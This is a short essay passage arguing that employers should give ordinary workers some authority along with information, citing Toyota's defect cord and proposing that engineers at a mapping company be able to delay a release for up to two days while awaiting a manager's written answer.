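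The most serious objection to these measures is that a company could inform all its employees and still change nothing. Alex Turner knew about Google's negotiations with the Pentagon for months, and the contract still went ahead.

Some employers give ordinary workers a small amount of authority along with the information. Toyota lets assembly-line workers pull a cord when they notice a defect, and the line stops if they and their team leader cannot fix it quickly. The mapping company could let any engineer delay a release for up to two days while she waited for a manager to answer her question in writing. Unlike a Toyota worker, who can see the defect, the engineer would need the complaints page to know when to delay a release.
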